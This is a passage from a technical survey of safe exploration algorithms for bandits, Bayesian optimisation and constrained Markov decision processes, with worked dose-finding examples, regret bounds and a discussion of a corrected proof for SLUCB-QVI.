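However, learning is slower where the curve is flat, because the learner observes costs, not scores, and a large change in the score there barely changes the cost. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the information that one patient provides about the score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the patient's risk. This is 0.21 at a risk of 0.30 but only 0.0099 at a risk of 0.01, so the learner needs about 21 times as many patients at the lower risk to estimate the score equally well.

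Sridharan and Yoo prove regret of order √T for this model when the action set is convex and all sufficiently small actions are safe. Their bound has an extra factor of c_max / c_min² compared with the one for linear costs, where c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest slopes of the curve. This factor is about 26 for slopes ranging from 0.09 to 0.21, and would be about 11 for a straight line with slope 0.09.

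The toxicity score max(0, k(a − 0.5)) from the previous section also has this form, but its curve is flat where k(a − 0.5) is negative. That makes c_min zero and the bound infinite, even though the learner there needed only a few dozen rounds. So a positive slope everywhere is enough for safe learning but not always necessary.

The safety guarantee depends on the assumed curve being right. If the true risk rises more steeply than the curve, the guarantee no longer holds, because the confidence set for the weights may exclude every accurate description of the cost.

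### Known regions for an unknown linear response

A safety constraint can also be nonlinear when each action produces several linear measurements that must stay inside a known region, as in the power-grid example. Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithms, ROFUL and Safe-PE, extend to such regions when they are convex, with the same regret rates.

*The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) allows far more general regions and lets the reward be any known bounded-slope function of the measurements. Like Safe-LUCB, its learner starts with random actions that are certain to be safe, then chooses optimistically among the actions it can certify as safe.

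The reward the learner loses depends on how sharp the region's corners are. If the learner knows the response only to within Δ, it must stay at least Δ from the boundary, which may keep it much further than Δ from the tip of a corner. Hutchinson and colleagues define the sharpness of a region as the largest distance from any of its points to the nearest point in the region that is at least Δ from the boundary.

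| Region | Sharpness | With Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Δ | 0.010 |
| Square | 1.41Δ | 0.014 |
| Triangle whose narrowest corner is 20 degrees | 5.8Δ | 0.058 |

For every convex region with a nonempty interior, sharpness is at most proportional to Δ when Δ is small, and Hutchinson and colleagues prove sublinear regret under this condition. Their proof also covers many nonconvex regions, but not those that narrow to a cusp. If a region's width at distance u from the tip is about u², a clearance of 0.01 keeps the learner roughly 0.1 away from the tip.

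The safe region can consist of separate pieces. Suppose action a produces the response θa, and the response is safe between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. At first the learner knows only that θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can safely play actions up to 2/3. Once those plays have narrowed θ to between 0.9 and 1.1, it knows that action 2.5 produces a response between 2.25 and 2.75, so it can play that action without trying any in between.

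This learner can cross a gap because it knows which responses are unsafe and because a single number, θ, determines the response to every action. The learner in the bump example doesn't know where the unsafe actions end.

### Smooth costs and SafeOpt

Often nobody knows a formula for the cost, but engineers are willing to assume that similar actions have similar costs. A Lipschitz constant L expresses this as a limit on the slope of the cost function. The SafeOpt algorithm of Sui and colleagues uses the rule that defines the reachable set, but with pessimistic costs. It certifies a new action if the pessimistic cost of a safe action, plus L times the distance between the two actions, is at most τ.

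Suppose the true cost of dose a is 0.4a², the cost limit is 0.30, and the learner knows that the cost's slope is at most 0.8. The learner starts at dose 0 and measures the cost of each dose it tries to within 0.02. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a margin of two standard errors, each measurement takes 100 plays. At dose 0 the pessimistic cost is at most 0.02, so the first step is at least 0.28/0.8 = 0.35. At dose 0.35 the true cost is 0.049, which allows a step to 0.64. The next doses are 0.78 and 0.83, and the process converges to 0.837, slightly below the highest safe dose of 0.866.

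Expanding the certified set as fast as possible would waste rounds on poor actions, so SafeOpt considers only two kinds of certified action. Potential maximisers have an optimistic reward at least as high as the best pessimistic reward found so far. Potential expanders would certify at least one new action if their true cost equalled their optimistic cost. SafeOpt plays the most uncertain of these actions.

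#### What SafeOpt guarantees

As the bump example showed, the best action may lie outside the reachable set, so SafeOpt's guarantee covers only that set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety functions. It proves that the learner eventually explores the whole reachable set to a chosen accuracy ε and recommends an action whose reward is within ε of the best in that set. *GoSafe* can interrupt dangerous trials, but it too finds the overall best action only when its own reachable set contains that action.

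A learner can certify actions as safe directly from the model's confidence intervals, without a Lipschitz constant. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) points out that this approach loses the guarantee about how far exploration will get. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) recovers a version of this guarantee by redefining the reachable set as all actions the model would certify if the learner kept reducing its uncertainty about the actions already certified.

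These guarantees cover the final recommendation but not regret, since a learner that explores the whole boundary of the safe set may play many low-reward actions on the way. Hutchinson and colleagues note that work on Gaussian processes, the models SafeOpt uses, typically assumes that the best action's cost is strictly below the limit. The dose example shows why. If the reward equals the dose and any dose is available, stopping at 0.837 instead of 0.866 loses about 0.03 per round, and more accurate measurements reduce the loss. But if the drug comes in fixed strengths, the learner can almost never certify that a strength with a cost of exactly 0.30 is safe.

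#### When the smoothness constant is wrong

The dose example also shows what happens when the learner assumes the wrong L. The true maximum slope is 0.8.

| Assumed L | Furthest certified dose, if any dose is available | Furthest certified dose, in steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.93 after one step (true cost 0.35) | 0.90 after one step (true cost 0.32) |
| 0.8 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.837, after more steps | 0.70 |
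| 5 | 0.837, after many more steps | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.837, after many more steps | 0 |

Setting L too low makes the learner break the constraint. If every dose is available, setting it too high just slows the learner down. But if doses come only in fixed strengths, an L that is too high can stop exploration completely, because the distance certified as safe becomes shorter than the gap to the next dose.

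Gaussian processes require a second constant that is harder to choose. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the costs of two actions are correlated. After some observations, it gives each action a predicted cost and a standard deviation. The pessimistic cost is the prediction plus β standard deviations. To justify its choice of β, the learner needs an upper bound B on the cost function's norm, which measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel.

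How far the learner can safely explore depends heavily on B. Suppose it measures a cost of 0.10 at action 0 without noise, so that β equals B, and the correlation between two actions at distance u is exp(−2u²). The learner can then certify actions up to 0.51 if B = 0.3, but only up to 0.10 if B = 1. If it assumes B = 0.3 when the true norm is 1, the cost at 0.51 could be as high as 0.86.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2. This removes the safety guarantee, and in simulations they found significant violations of the resulting bounds even in fairly easy problems. Using a valid β restored safety, but only when the bound on the norm was correct. They know of no way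 to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Their alternative, LoSBO, doesn't use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It relies on a Lipschitz constant and a known bound E on the noise, so it certifies a new action a′ after observing a cost C at action a if

C + E + L · |a − a′| ≤ τ.

The Gaussian process then only determines which certified action to try. Engineers can often estimate both constants from physics or simulation, but the method is not useful when outcomes are 0 or 1. If a dose has a 30 percent risk, the noise for a patient with an adverse event is 0.70, so the noise bound E must be at least 0.70. An observed cost of 0 therefore gives an upper bound of at least 0.70, far above a limit of 0.30.

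*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. It generates random functions that fit the observations and sets B close to the largest norm among them. It needs at least 64 random functions to have 99 percent confidence that B exceeds the true norm with probability at least 0.9. With δ = 0.05 for the remaining error, the guaranteed probability that every action is safe is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

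This guarantee requires the true function's norm to behave like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. That is a strong assumption, because the designer chooses how to generate the random functions, and the real system may not resemble them. The method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution. One advantage is that B can shrink as data accumulate. Tokmak and colleagues used the method to tune the controller of a real inverted pendulum.

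#### Reaching separate safe regions

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) treats an action as safe if an optimistic estimate of its safety, the prediction plus β standard deviations, is high enough. This lets the learner jump between safe regions. The paper chooses β so that each action is safe with probability at least α.

This guarantee requires Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and α is the guaranteed probability of safety. A positive β makes Φ(β) greater than one half, so α must be below one half. Guaranteeing safety with probability 0.95 would require a β of −1.64 or lower, which would make the estimate pessimistic instead of optimistic. The paper argues that in many applications a fair share of actions is safe even under random search. That may justify the method for a robot in simulation,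 but the guarantee is much weaker than the per-action constraint.

In some physical systems, a learner can also try uncertified actions safely because a single action doesn't cause harm immediately. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner et al., 2025) considers a system whose state changes at a limited speed. When the learner can certify a control input as safe, it uses that input. Otherwise, it tries the input that looks best under optimistic assumptions, takes a measurement and updates its model. If it measures often enough, it finds a certified input before the state reaches the edge of the safe set.

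The method works with high probability if, in every state, some input is safe with a known margin. The learner also needs a function that measures how close the state is to danger, and a correct norm bound of the kind that Fiedler and colleagues criticise. Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. A drug trial has no equivalent measure of closeness to danger if a single dose can cause the adverse event.

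### Expanding a feasible zone

In a system that moves between states, smoothness also has to tell the learner where an untried action might lead. The safe exploration method of Yang and colleagues starts from a model that lists the possible next states for every combination of state and action. It then repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone, where the current model guarantees that the learner can stay safe forever.
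2. Observe what happens throughout the zone. Then remove from the model every possible outcome, inside or outside the zone, that contradicts the observations or would require next states to change faster than a Lipschitz constant L allows.

The process stops when neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues call this point an equilibrium and prove that the zone never shrinks before reaching it. Finding every removable outcome is computationally intractable, so they use a simpler test that finds only some of them. This can leave the zone smaller than necessary but doesn't make it unsafe.

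Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems without noise, and it never violated a constraint. In the first, the learner controls an object's position and speed on a grid of whole numbers. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73.

| Assumed L | Iterations until the zone stopped growing | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
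| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10 percent did not change the final zone, but overestimating it by 16 percent nearly stopped exploration. The grid probably explains part of this, because a slightly looser bound may fail to exclude even one more outcome, and without that first exclusion the zone never starts to grow.

The learner's starting knowledge mattered just as much. In the runs above, it knew the system exactly for states within 2 units of the centre and actions within 1 unit. Reducing the state distance to 1 unit shrank the final zone from 100 percent to 0.44 percent of the maximum.

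Of the other two systems, a simulated unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle reached 95.78 percent of the largest possible zone, and a pendulum reached 52.05 percent. The pendulum's figure fell to 8.55 percent when the assumed L rose from 3 to 4. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether a true limit of safe exploration or their simplified test stopped the pendulum's zone from growing.

They suggest starting with a high L and lowering it gradually, without going below the true value. This is risky because the learner can discover that L is too low only if it observes a change steeper than L allows inside the zone it has already explored, and the steepest changes may be outside. Lowering L also doesn't help the learner reach separate feasible zones. Yang and colleagues expect exploration to stay in the zone connected to its starting point unless somebody restarts it elsewhere.

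### Costs that rise with one variable

SafeOpt's guarantees do not include a regret bound. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) obtains sublinear regret by assuming that the cost always rises with one variable, s. Each action is a pair (s, x), where s is a number from 0 to 1, and every action with s = 0 is safe. In a trial of two drugs, s could be the dose of the first drug and x the dose of the second.

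This assumption gives the learner a safe route to every permitted action, because if (s, x) is within the limit, so is every action with the same x and a smaller s. The cost can have any number of bumps as x changes, since the learner can start at s = 0 on either side of a bump and never has to cross it. The most demanding part of the assumption is that someone must already know a safe starting point for every x. With only a few known safe points, Losalka and Scarlett's method still works, but its regret is measured against the best reachable action.

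Monotonicity alone isn't enough for low regret. Losalka and Scarlett also assume that the cost rises with s at a rate of at least m, which rules out long flat stretches just below the limit. They assume the reward rises with s at a rate of at most L_r, which rules out a drug that works only at the full dose. They argue that conditions like these are unavoidable in general. The learner also needs valid bounds on the norms of the cost and reward functions.

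Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses the two rates to decide where exploration is worthwhile. Suppose the limit is 0.30, m = 0.4 and L_r = 1. For one value of x, the largest certified s is 0.5, where the pessimistic cost is 0.30 and the optimistic cost is 0.22. Even if the optimistic cost is right, the cost must reach the limit by

s = 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.4 = 0.7.

Increasing s from 0.5 to 0.7 can raise the reward by at most 0.2, so if the optimistic reward at s = 0.5 is 0.45, no permitted action beyond that point can have a reward above 0.65.

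The learner compares this with the pessimistic rewards of other certified actions. If one of them is 0.70, it stops expanding for this x. If the optimistic rewards of the certified actions with this x are also below 0.70, it drops this x altogether. For each remaining x, it keeps the certified action with the highest optimistic reward and, where expansion could help, the boundary action. It then plays the candidate it is most uncertain about across all values of x. For a boundary action, that includes uncertainty about the cost.

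Regret is sublinear because an action on the boundary can be much worse than the best permitted one only while the learner is uncertain about it. In the example, the interval for the cost has a length of 0.08, so stopping at s = 0.5 loses at most 0.2 compared with larger permitted values of s. When the interval shrinks to 0.02, the loss is at most 0.05. In general it is at most L_r / m times the length of the interval. Adding up the lengths over T rounds gives

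Regret(T) = O( (1 + L_r/m) · ( β_c √(Tγ_c) + β_r √(Tγ_r) ) ).

Here β_c and β_r set the widths of the confidence intervals for cost and reward, and γ_c and γ_r measure how much can be learned about each function from T observations. For very smooth functions, γ grows only as a power of log T, so the regret is close to √T. The ratio L_r/m plays the same role as (1 − r0)/(τ − c0) in the linear bound, and is large when a small increase in cost comes with a large increase in reward.

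Losalka and Scarlett simulated a trial of two drugs in which toxicity rose with both doses and efficacy peaked at intermediate ones. M-SafeOpt chose no unsafe dose, and its average regret kept falling. A version of SafeOpt and a purely exploratory method did worse because they continued to sample poor combinations. M-SafeOpt never found the true safety boundary for some values of x, but this did not hurt its performance because the best dose was elsewhere.

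The same approach can find the best dose for every kind of patient. Here x stands for the patient's characteristics, and the learner never drops an x because each kind of patient needs its own dose.

### Measuring whether safe actions teach enough

Each of the assumptions so far lets the learner gain information about the cost by giving up reward. Sridharan and Yoo base a general theory on this tradeoff, for any function class and any action set. In their setting, the learner sees every action's reward but observes a noisy cost only for the action it played.

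Their algorithm uses two existing methods as components, which they call oracles. A regression oracle predicts costs, with a known limit R on its total squared error. An online learning oracle chooses good actions without regard to safety. Each round has five steps:

1. The learner keeps every cost function whose total squared distance from the regression oracle's past predictions is at most R.
2. It forms an optimistic set of the actions that at least one of these functions puts within the limit, and a pessimistic set of the actions that all of them do.
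3. The online learning oracle recommends a probability distribution over the optimistic set.
4. A mapping converts the recommendation into a distribution over the pessimistic set.
5. The learner draws an action from the converted distribution and updates both oracles.

The learner may randomise, but it draws only from the pessimistic set, so it satisfies the per-action constraint.

The difficult part is the mapping in step 4. In the linear model, it can simply scale the recommended action back until it is certified. For other models, Sridharan and Yoo measure the quality of a mapping by

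V_κ = (reward lost by converting the recommendation) − κ · (uncertainty about the cost of the action played).

The first term is the largest loss any outcome of the round could produce. The uncertainty is the difference between the largest and smallest costs that the remaining functions assign to the action, averaged over the learner's draw. If V_κ is never positive for some fixed κ, the learner loses reward for safety only when it also learns something about the cost.

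The table shows the difference using examples from earlier sections. For each example, it covers the most informative action that is certain to be safe in the first round.

| Example | Reward lost | Uncertainty | Smallest κ that makes V_κ zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated arms | 1 | 0 | None |
| The same two arms with a halfway action | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Bump or plateau | At least 0.605 | 0 | None |
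| Toxicity score max(0, k(a − 0.5)), k at most 10 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.57 |

In the last row, the learner plays action 0.53. The required κ changes as the learner's estimate of k improves, but it never exceeds 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. By this measure, this nonlinear cost is therefore no harder than many linear ones, even though half of the actions provide no information.

For linear costs with limit b, scaling back gives κ ≤ D/b, where D is the loss's steepest slope times the length of the longest action. The size of the uncertainty cancels out, as it did in the calculation of LC-LUCB's reward bonus.

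#### The regret bound and the lower bound

The full regret bound also depends on how long the cost functions can keep surprising the learner. The eluder dimension E(α) is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is still a surprise. An action is a surprise if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier actions but differ by more than α on this one. A class of N functions has an eluder dimension of at most N − 1, and for linear functions with d features it is of order d log(1/α). With high probability,

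Regret(T) ≤ Σ V_κ + κ · min over α of ( αT + 20 · R · E(α)/α ) + (regret of the online learning oracle) + √(2T log(1/δ)).

If R · E(α) stays near a constant N, the best choice of α makes the middle term about 9κ√(NT). When V_κ is never positive and the online learning oracle has regret of order √T, total regret is also of order √T.

The learner doesn't need to know κ in advance. It can treat the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to √T as the arms of a separate bandit problem and learn which works best. For a million rounds, there are about ten values. The search adds regret of order √(T log T), and it is safe because every value leads to a certified action.

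Suppose the eluder dimension is finite and, for some κ, the average of V_κ stays above zero in the long run under every possible mapping. Sridharan and Yoo also prove that, in this case, no algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every round can have sublinear regret.

The proof uses a mapping that always plays the most uncertain certified action. Since the eluder dimension is finite, the learner can eventually estimate the costs of all certified actions to any desired precision. If V_κ still averages more than zero, the best certified action must be worse than the best safe action by a fixed amount, and more data cannot certify a better one. The general two-world argument then applies.

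The lower bound is only asymptotic, so it separates problems where safe learning is possible in the long run from those where it isn't, but it doesn't show how much regret is unavoidable over 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. It also covers only problems without contexts, in which the losses are the same in every round.

The upper bound has practical limits too. For general classes, Sridharan and Yoo prove that a suitable online learning oracle exists but don't show how to build one, and finding the best mapping requires solving an optimisation problem over distributions and functions, which may be very hard. They give a complete algorithm for linear losses with linear costs. They leave open the bandit version, in which the learner sees the reward of only the action it played, just as a patient's response shows the benefit of only the dose they received.

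## Constraints per step and per episode in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a Markov decision process to model problems in which an action affects later costs, such as choosing a patient's weekly dose. Each episode has H steps. At each step, the learner observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a cost. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state.

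A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the expected total cost of an episode:

E[ c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ τ.

The expectation averages over the policy's random choices and the states the learner visits, so a low cost at one step can offset a high cost at another.

For example, let an episode be one patient's two-week course of treatment. The patient's condition and dose determine the risk of an adverse event each week:

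| Condition | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weakened | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Every patient starts in normal condition. A high dose in the first week leaves half the patients weakened in the second week, while a low dose weakens nobody. The expected number of adverse events per course must not exceed 0.40.

A cautious policy gives the low dose in both weeks, for a total cost of 0.20. A stronger policy gives the high dose in the first week. In the second week, it gives the high dose to normal patients and the low dose to weakened ones. Its total cost is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45, slightly over the limit.

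### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure lists the probability of every combination of state and action at each step. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding cost and adding up the results gives the expected total cost, which is therefore linear in the occupancy measure for any cost function.

The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set. If a doctor tosses a coin at the start of each course to choose between two policies, the resulting occupancy measure is the weighted average of theirs. The last column shows what happens when the doctor chooses the stronger policy with probability 0.8:

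| Situation and dose | Cautious | Stronger | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, high dose | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Week 1, low dose | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Week 2, normal, high dose | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Week 2, normal, low dose | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Week 2, weakened, low dose | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected total cost | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The mixture meets the limit exactly only if the doctor tosses the coin once per course. Tossing a new coin each week, with the same probability of 0.8, gives a total cost of 0.408. Patients still in normal condition in the second week are more likely to have had the low dose in the first, and keeping the probability fixed does not account for this. To match the mixture, a policy that randomises every week must give the high dose to 80 percent of patients in the first week but to only two thirds of those still in normal condition in the second. Total cost is linear in the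 occupancy measure, but not in the probabilities that a policy assigns to actions in each state.

### Learning from a known safe policy

A learner that doesn't know the costs or the transition probabilities can use the same kind of mixture to stay within the limit. It needs a known safe policy, whose expected total cost c0 is below τ. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that works this way. At the start of each episode, S-OPS picks a promising candidate policy whose optimistic total cost is within the limit. It then computes the candidate's pessimistic total cost w. If w is above τ, it runs the candidate for the whole episode with probability

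(τ − c0) / (w − c0)

and runs the safe policy otherwise. This is the same formula that gives the furthest certified point on a segment in a linear bandit.

In the two-week example, w is 2 before any data arrive, because the risk could be as high as 1 in each week. The learner can then run the candidate with probability 0.20/1.80 = 1/9. As in a bandit with an expected constraint, it collects data on the candidate before it can show that the candidate is safe, so one patient in nine follows an untested policy for the whole course.

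*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule when there are several rewards, such as relieving symptoms and preserving energy, and a user chooses the weight of each. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy the learner executes violates no constraint. The toss counts as part of the policy, so this guarantee is also about an average.

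After T episodes, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it used and returns a single policy with that average. This policy satisfies the limit because the set of safe occupancy measures is convex. On a scale that combines the rewards, it falls short of the best safe policy by order 1/√T. A second version explores once, without knowing the weights, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without more data.

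If the learner doesn't know the safe policy's cost, it must first estimate that cost. This takes at most about 12,700 courses under Li and colleagues' bound in the two-week example, with 100,000 courses in total and δ = 0.05. If the learner doesn't know any safe policy, their method allows violations in an initial phase while it looks for one.

#### How much regret the safe policy adds

Running the safe policy loses reward, but Zuo and Stradi show that this loss is limited. Rearranging the mixing formula gives

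(probability of the safe policy) × (τ − c0) = (probability of the candidate) × (w − τ).

The excess w − τ comes entirely from uncertainty, because S-OPS considers only candidates whose optimistic cost is within the limit. Running the candidate reduces that uncertainty, so the learner relies heavily on the safe policy only while each run still provides a lot of information.

Let G be the safe policy's safety gap, τ − c0, and let ρ be the largest safety gap that any policy has. For G below 1, and leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem, Zuo and Stradi compare these regret bounds for algorithms with zero violation:

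| Algorithm | Regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | √T/G + 1/G² |
| DOPE+ (2025) | √T/G + 1/G² |
| S-OPS, original analysis (2025) | √T/G² |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √T/G |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(Gρ) |

The first two bounds assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution. The other three allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, although costs must still come from a fixed distribution.

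MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, first searches for a better safe policy, using the original one to stay within the limit. The search takes on the order of 1/(Gρ) episodes and finds a policy with a gap of at least ρ/2. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the new policy in place of the original. With G = 0.05, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, the bound falls from 20,000 for S-OPS to about 2,040 for MA-OPS. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with zero violation can improve on how this rate depends on T, G and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors.

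*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the number of episodes a learner needs also depends on how strictly the final policy must satisfy the limit. Suppose the learner must find a policy within ε of the best, with S states and A actions. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the learner needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as without any constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the learner needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes, which is 100 times as many when H = 10 and ρ = 1. Both results allow violations during learning.

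### Limits at every step

The phrase "stepwise constraint" needs care because a policy can meet the limit on average at each step and still exceed it for some patients. Suppose the limit in the two-week example is 0.25 per week. Under the stronger policy, the average risk is 0.20 in the first week and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25 in the second. The policy therefore satisfies the stepwise constraint of Li and colleagues, which limits the expected cost at a given step, even though every weakened patient faces a risk of 0.30.

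A stricter version applies the limit in every state that the learner reaches. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe if its own mean cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. Safe actions are therefore determined backwards from the last step. In the example, even the low dose has a risk above the 0.25 limit for a weakened patient, so the weakened condition has no safe action. The high dose can weaken the patient, so it is unsafe in the first week even though its own risk is only 0.20.

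Zuo and colleagues do not assume that the learner knows any safe policy. Their algorithm rules out an action only when the data show that it is unsafe, so it breaks the constraint while learning. Total violation over T episodes grows as √T in the worst case. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed amount, total violation grows only as a power of log T.

They also find that a safety constraint can make rewards easier to learn. In the example, every safy policy gives the low dose in the first week, so the patient's condition never changes and the learner doesn't have to average over random changes. But the learner must first discover that the high dose can weaken patients. If it weakened only one patient in 1,000, the learner would give about 1,000 high doses on average before seeing this happen.

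### A per-action limit in linear models

Amani and colleagues assume a known safe action in every state, which lets the learner avoid violations. In their linear Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a feature vector, and the mean reward, the mean cost and the probability of each next state are linear in these features. The expected future reward is then also linear in the features, so the learner can estimate it by regression.

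The first of their two algorithms, SLUCB-QVI, is the one that enforces the per-action constraint and needs star-convex features in every state. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and does the following for each state:

1. It certifies actions whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, as in a linear bandit.
2. It estimates each action's Q-value, which is the reward at this step plus the largest expected reward from the remaining steps, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
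3. It sets the state's value to the largest Q-value among the certified actions.

During the episode, the learner plays the certified action with the highest Q-value. The bonus has a multiplier of 1 + 2H/(τ − c0), where c0 is the safe action's cost. LC-LUCB has 1 − r0 in place of H, because a bandit learner that plays a worse action than the best one can lose at most one round's reward. In reinforcement learning, a worse action can also lead to a worse state and reduce the reward from the rest of the episode.

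SLUCB-QVI never broke the constraint when Amani and colleagues tested it on simulated problems with 10,000 episodes of three steps each. They compared it with a standard algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward. Increasing that multiple reduced both the standard algorithm's violations and its reward.

The second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, limits the expected cost in each state, averaged over the learner's random choice of action. It doesn't need star-convexity, because the learner can choose randomly between a risky action and the safe one.

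#### An error in the regret proof

Roknilamouki and colleagues found a mistake in the regret proof for SLUCB-QVI. It concerns the regression in step 2, where the algorithm adds the observed reward from each past step to the current estimate of the next state's value, then fits a linear function to these sums. The estimated values depend on the same data as the regression, so error bounds that assume a fixed target do not apply.

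The standard remedy is to prove the error bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. Since there are infinitely many, the proof uses a finite collection chosen so that every possible value function is within a small distance κ of one in the collection. The size of the smallest such collection is called the covering number, and the confidence interval widens with the square root of its logarithm.

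Without constraints, this number is easy to bound, because if two sets of Q-values differ by at most 0.01 for every action, so do their maxima. Amani and colleagues relied on this argument, but it works only if both maxima are over the same actions. In SLUCB-QVI, the certified set changes with the data, so two estimates with identical Q-values can produce very different values if only one of them certifies a good action.

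Roknilamouki and colleagues repair the proof by separating changes in the Q-values from changes in the set of certified actions. For two value functions V1 and V2 based on slightly different data, they define a third, V3, with the Q-values of V1 and the certified actions of V2. Since V2 and V3 maximise over the same actions, the standard argument bounds the difference between them.

V1 and V3 have the same Q-values but different certified actions, and here the proof uses star-convexity. Take the safe action's cost to be zero, and let Δ measure the difference between the two cost estimates. If an action is certified for V1, the point that lies a fraction

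τ / (τ + Δ)

of the way from the safe action to it is certified for V3. With τ = 0.30 and Δ = 0.01, this fraction is about 0.97, so the two values are close. With τ = 0.01 and the same Δ, it is only 0.5. A smaller τ therefore requires a finer collection of functions, which adds a factor of √log(1/τ) to the regret bound. The corrected regret over T episodes is of order

(1 + 1/τ) · √log(1/τ) · √(d³H⁴T),

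apart from other logarithmic factors.

The correction makes little difference to the size of the bound, because in the exact formula 1/τ appears inside a logarithm that also contains d, T and 1/δ. With five features, 10,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, including 1/τ widens the confidence interval for future reward by about 8 percent. The mistake did not affect safety, because the algorithm certifies actions using only the cost regression, whose target is the observed cost.

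RSLUCB-QVI also maximises over a set that changes with the data, so its proof has the same gap. The same repair should work without any condition on the actions, because the probability distributions that the learner chooses from always form a convex set.

#### When the action set has gaps

The repair fails if the intermediate action doesn't exist. Roknilamouki and colleagues give an example in Lemma 5.3. The states are the integers from 1 to S, and the available actions are the numbers in [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1]. The Q-value of action a is a itself. In state s, the learner certifies action a if m·s·a ≤ τ, where m is its estimate of an unknown cost parameter. The value of a state is the largest certified action.

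Take τ = 2/3, the limit that their proof implicitly uses, and look at state 100:

| Estimate m | Largest a with 100·m·a ≤ 2/3 | Value if every action from 0 to 1 exists | Value with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1/99 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.333 |

The estimates differ by only about 0.0001, but with the gap the value drops by half. The same thing happens at other states. Any two of the S value functions for m = 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/S differ by at least 1/3 in some state, so no function can be less than 1/6 away from both. The covering number for any κ below 1/6 is therefore at least S.

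This lower bound is less of a problem when the number of states is finite, because the confidence interval depends on the logarithm of the covering number. For a covering number of one million, the logarithm is only about 14. With infinitely many states, the covering number can be infinite, and the proof then gives no regret bound. Safe learning may still be possible in that case, since the lemma shows only that this method of proof fails.

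#### Exploring near the safe action first

For sets with gaps, Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption, which has two parts. First, in every state, the learner can play any action whose features are within ε of the safe action's, apart from one direction that the linear model rules out. Second, if an action's cost is between τ − ι and τ, for some constant ι, the set contains the segment from that action towards the safe one, at least until the cost falls to τ − ι. The set can have gaps anywhere else.

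Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, plays random actions at distance ε from the safe action in the first K′ episodes. These actions are safe from the start, because the assumption requires ε to be less than τ/√d and the weight vector's length is at most √d. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm follows the same procedure as SLUCB-QVI.

The first phase makes the learner's cost estimates accurate enough to certify every action whose cost is at most τ − ι. A small change in the estimates then affects only actions with costs close to the limit, and the second part of the assumption ensures that each of these actions has a nearby substitute. Gaps therefore no longer cause jumps in the value function, and the bound on the covering number holds again. The regret is of the same order as in the star-convex case, plus a term of order 1/(ε²ι²) for the first phase.

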